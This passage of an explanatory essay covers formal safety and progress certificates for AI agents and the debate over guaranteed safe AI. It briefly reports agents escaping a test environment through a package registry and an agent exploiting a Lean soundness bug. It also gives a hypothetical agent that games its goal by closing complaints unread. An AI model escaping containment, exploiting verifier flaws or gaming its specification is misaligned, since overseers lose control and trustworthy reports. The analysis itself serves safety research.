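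A model broad enough to cover every reaction by customers and competitors will often include such a worst case. A certificate that requires the Lyapunov function to decrease only on average could tolerate bad months, but someone would have to know how likely those months are. People also adapt to the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate a safety estimate based on earlier driving.

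### When the task has no end

A task that never ends can't have a ranking function. A company can instead make recurring promises, such as shipping every order within five days. A separate ranking function counts down for each order, and a forward-invariant set can show that cash never falls below zero. Together they prove that the company keeps shipping and stays solvent, but not that it gets closer to a larger aim.

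When an agent tries to prove a statement that nobody has proved, nobody knows whether it can succeed. Suppose a program tries every text of up to 1,000 characters in a 100-character alphabet. The number of texts left to try is a ranking function that starts at about $10^{2000}$. It proves that the search ends, but not that it finds a proof. A ranking function that proved success would count the texts left before the first valid proof. That number is finite only if a proof exists, and anyone who could compute it would know where to find the proof.

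Failed attempts to find a proof don't show that none exists, because the search may not have reached it yet. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI gave an internal model roughly 4,000 mathematical problems and released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. The problems the model failed to solve may still have solutions.

### Why no general method exists

A program halts from a given start exactly when the states it visits have a ranking function. An algorithm that always either returned such a function or correctly reported that none exists would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing's theorem rules out.

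For a single starting state, a method can find a ranking function whenever one exists by running the program until it halts and counting the steps. The method never finishes if the program runs forever. For infinitely many starting states, no sound method can confirm that a program reaches the goal set for every program that does so from all of them.

Proposing better candidates doesn't remove this limit. Kang and Kim study a loop in which a model proposes candidates and a checker tests each one, up to some computable number of tries. They prove that if no algorithm can decide which problems have an answer, the loop fails to find an answer for infinitely many that have one. If it failed on only finitely many, the loop and a table of those exceptions would together decide which problems have an answer. The result also applies to a language model that proposes Lyapunov functions to a verifier.

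These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular program can still have a simple proof, as Euclid's algorithm does. The usual proof of safety uses an invariant, which serves the same purpose as a barrier function.

Kang and Kim recommend designing a system that contains an agent so that a safety proof exists before deployment, rather than building it first and then looking for a proof. A step budget is a simple way to guarantee that the agent stops. If software stops the agent after 10,000 actions, the number of actions left is a ranking function, but it doesn't show that the agent will have done its job.

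Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a stronger limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let $x$ record a situation, the agent's response and the policy it should follow. Hasan proves that, for large enough $n$, no fixed sound proof system can prove the statement "$x$ complies with the policy and has complexity above $n$". Otherwise a short program could search all proofs for such a statement and print the $x$ in it, which would mean that $x$ has complexity below $n$.

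A fixed system can prove that a text complies with a policy even when it can't prove that the text is complex. So it doesn't follow, as Hasan concludes, that no fixed system can certify every complex case that complies. For example, if the policy is that a response must be no longer than the request, counting characters proves compliance, however complex the text is.

### From a proof to a deployed agent

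Kang and Kim list four conditions under which a safety proof applies to a deployed system:

- **The verifier accepts only valid proofs.** In 2026, Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs that AI systems had helped to find. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction.
- **The underlying theory is consistent.** An inconsistent theory proves everything, including false claims of safety.
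- **The formal definitions mean what people intended.** A proof that a program meets a specification doesn't show that the specification captures "no escape".
- **The deployed system can do nothing that the model can't.** In July 2026, agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment through its package registry. The tests had treated the registry as a way to fetch software, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid proof about the tested model would not have stopped them.

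If a consistent theory proves a safety claim of this kind, the claim is true. A violation would be a finite event, so if one could occur, the theory could prove that too, contradicting the safety theorem.

A proof that an agent will reach its goal set requires a theory whose theorems about halting are true, which consistency alone does not guarantee. Take a consistent theory $T$, such as standard arithmetic, and add the false axiom that $T$ contains a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged theory is still consistent. Yet it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in $T$ will eventually halt, when in fact it never does.

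### Arriving at the wrong place

Suppose an agent handles customer complaints. Its goal set $G$ contains the states with no open complaints, and $V$ is the number still open. The agent closes one complaint per step without reading it. The certificate is valid, and if the agent starts with 50 complaints and no new ones arrive, it reaches $G$ in 50 steps. A verifier can check that $V$ falls, but people have to judge whether $G$ describes what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such specifications are hard to write without leaving a substantial gap between what people specify and what they intend.

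A certificate doesn't rule out side effects, even when the goal is well chosen. If a variable appears in neither $V$ nor $G$ and doesn't affect the rest of the state, two policies can treat it in opposite ways and have the same certificate. For example, if the model doesn't include a vase, a robot that knocks it over on the way to its dock still counts as having reached the goal.

Adding the broken vase to the unsafe set turns the task into a reach-avoid problem, but someone has to think of each possible harm. Listing the permitted states and treating all others as unsafe removes that requirement, but it also forbids harmless states that nobody thought to list. Neither approach covers changes that the state variables don't record.

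### Plans that first move away from the goal

A good plan can also make an obvious measure of progress worse for a while. Suppose a firm has £30,000, earns £10,000 a month and wants £100,000. It would get there in seven months by saving, or in five if it first spent the £30,000 on a machine that doubles its income.

| Month | Cash (£ thousand) | Still missing (£ thousand) | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
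| 0, before buying | 30 | 70 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 3 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The amount still missing rises in the first month, so it isn't a ranking function, but it still satisfies a multi-step condition similar to the one Long and colleagues used. If $V \ge 0$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ within $M$ steps from every state outside the goal, the agent reaches the goal within $MV(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps. Here $M = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, which gives a limit of 14 months.

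If $V$ is always at least $\varepsilon$ lower exactly $M$ steps later, the sum of its current value and its values over the next $M-1$ steps is an ordinary ranking function. Each step removes $V(x_t)$ from this sum and adds $V(x_{t+M})$, so the sum falls by at least $\varepsilon$. For the firm, the sums are 150, 140, 100, 60, 20 and 0. A suitable one-step function can therefore prove everything the multi-step condition can, but the multi-step condition lets people keep a simple measure.

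The number of months left is a better $V$, but using it requires including the machine in the state and knowing in advance that the machine will double the firm's income.

Proof search has the same difficulty. Splitting one open problem into three lemmas triples the number of open problems. Suppose each split produces at most three subproblems, each one level simpler, and the prover solves level-zero problems directly. If a level-$d$ problem has weight $4^d$, the total weight falls at every step. For example, a level-two problem weighs 16, and its three subproblems together weigh 12. A level-five problem therefore takes at most $4^5 = 1{,}024$ steps. But this bound depends on the number of levels, which nobody knows in advance for an unsolved theorem.

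The multi-step condition needs a similar guess, because the operator has to fix $M$ beforehand. If an investment may take three years to pay off, an operator who sets $M = 36$ months may have to wait that long to learn that the investment has failed.

### A certificate for generative models

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, proposes a certificate for $K$ generative models that keep updating themselves within one institution. If $W^k$ is the vector of model $k$'s weights, the function is

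$$V = \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^K\|W^k\|^2.$$

$V$ is smallest when every weight is zero. Nagaraj acknowledges that setting all of a generative model's weights to zero destroys it, and that the equations don't include task performance. The paper therefore recommends applying the theory to something smaller than the full set of weights, such as an adapter or a summary of the model's state. If zero stands for a validated version, $V$ measures how far the models have drifted from it. Learning a useful skill then raises $V$ as much as acquiring a fault of the same size, so a falling $V$ isn't evidence of progress on any task.

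The certificate does show how models that are stable alone can be unstable together. Leaving out noise, take two models with one weight each:

$$\dot w_1 = -\alpha w_1 - \gamma w_2, \qquad \dot w_2 = -\alpha w_2 - \gamma w_1.$$

Without coupling, both weights shrink to zero at rate $\alpha$. Coupling makes the difference $w_1 - w_2$ change at the rate $(\gamma-\alpha)(w_1-w_2)$, so it grows whenever $\gamma > \alpha$. For larger groups, the threshold depends on which models influence which. With five models and $\alpha = 0.1$, the group stays stable up to $\gamma = 0.40$ if all the models influence each other equally, but only up to $\gamma = 0.10$ if four of them are linked only to the fifth.

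Nagaraj also shows that a seemingly natural daily check is worthless. The check tests the decrease condition at the models' current weights, but in the stable range the declared equations imply that condition at every state. Suppose the equations make the average rate of change of $V$ equal to $-0.2V + \beta$, and the check requires at most $-0.1V + \beta$. The models then pass by a margin of $0.1V$, which is 1 at $V = 10$ and 100 at $V = 1{,}000$, so models whose weights had blown up would pass by the widest margin.

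Under the paper's governance procedure, firms would still submit this proof daily. Nagaraj also suggests checking whether the measured $V$ stays within the range the equations predict, which is a better test because a system that departs from its equations can fail it.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. An untrusted AI could do the hard work of finding a proof, and simple, reliable hardware could check it before allowing an action. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety.

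Dalrymple and colleagues divide the task among a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They argue that testing alone can't give strong assurance, since testers may miss the failures that matter. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

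Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

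Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years, while a leading effort in 2022 simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise argues that the necessary biology is far beyond current science. Dickson adds that even with a proof, a user would struggle to confirm that it describes the machine they are using.

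Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be reliable without being precise. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a whole body. In a comment on the reply, Omohundro proposes an even simpler safeguard, a machine that makes only DNA sequences on an approved list. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a particular machine.

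Such caution works better for proving safety than for proving that an agent will reach its goal. A synthesis machine that refuses every order satisfies its safety specification but never makes anything. Ammann suggests specifying performance separately and treating the two requirements together as a reach-avoid problem. The proof then again needs a model in which the agent makes progress even in the worst case.

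Part of the dispute is about what "guaranteed" means. Dickson takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out that the position paper allows a specification to include probabilities of harm. Ammann adds that guarantees over short periods can be useful if a cautious backup controller is ready. The verifier then has to prove only that, over the next two steps, the main controller won't put the system in a state the backup couldn't recover from.

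Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains. A commenter beneath the reply objects that advocates describe closed domains when arguing that the method is feasible, but general AI when arguing that it is important. For an agent that runs a company and negotiates with customers in ordinary language, Ammann's concession largely settles the question in the critics' favour.

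Recent results have strengthened the case for verified software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Dickson had already expected AI to help with proofs, but thought modelling and specification would be harder. These results don't answer that objection, because the rules for how a processor executes code are already precise.

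The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also changed its plans for Safeguarded AI, a programme it funds. It dropped a planned machine-learning project because it expected frontier models to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme will now probably begin with applications in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.
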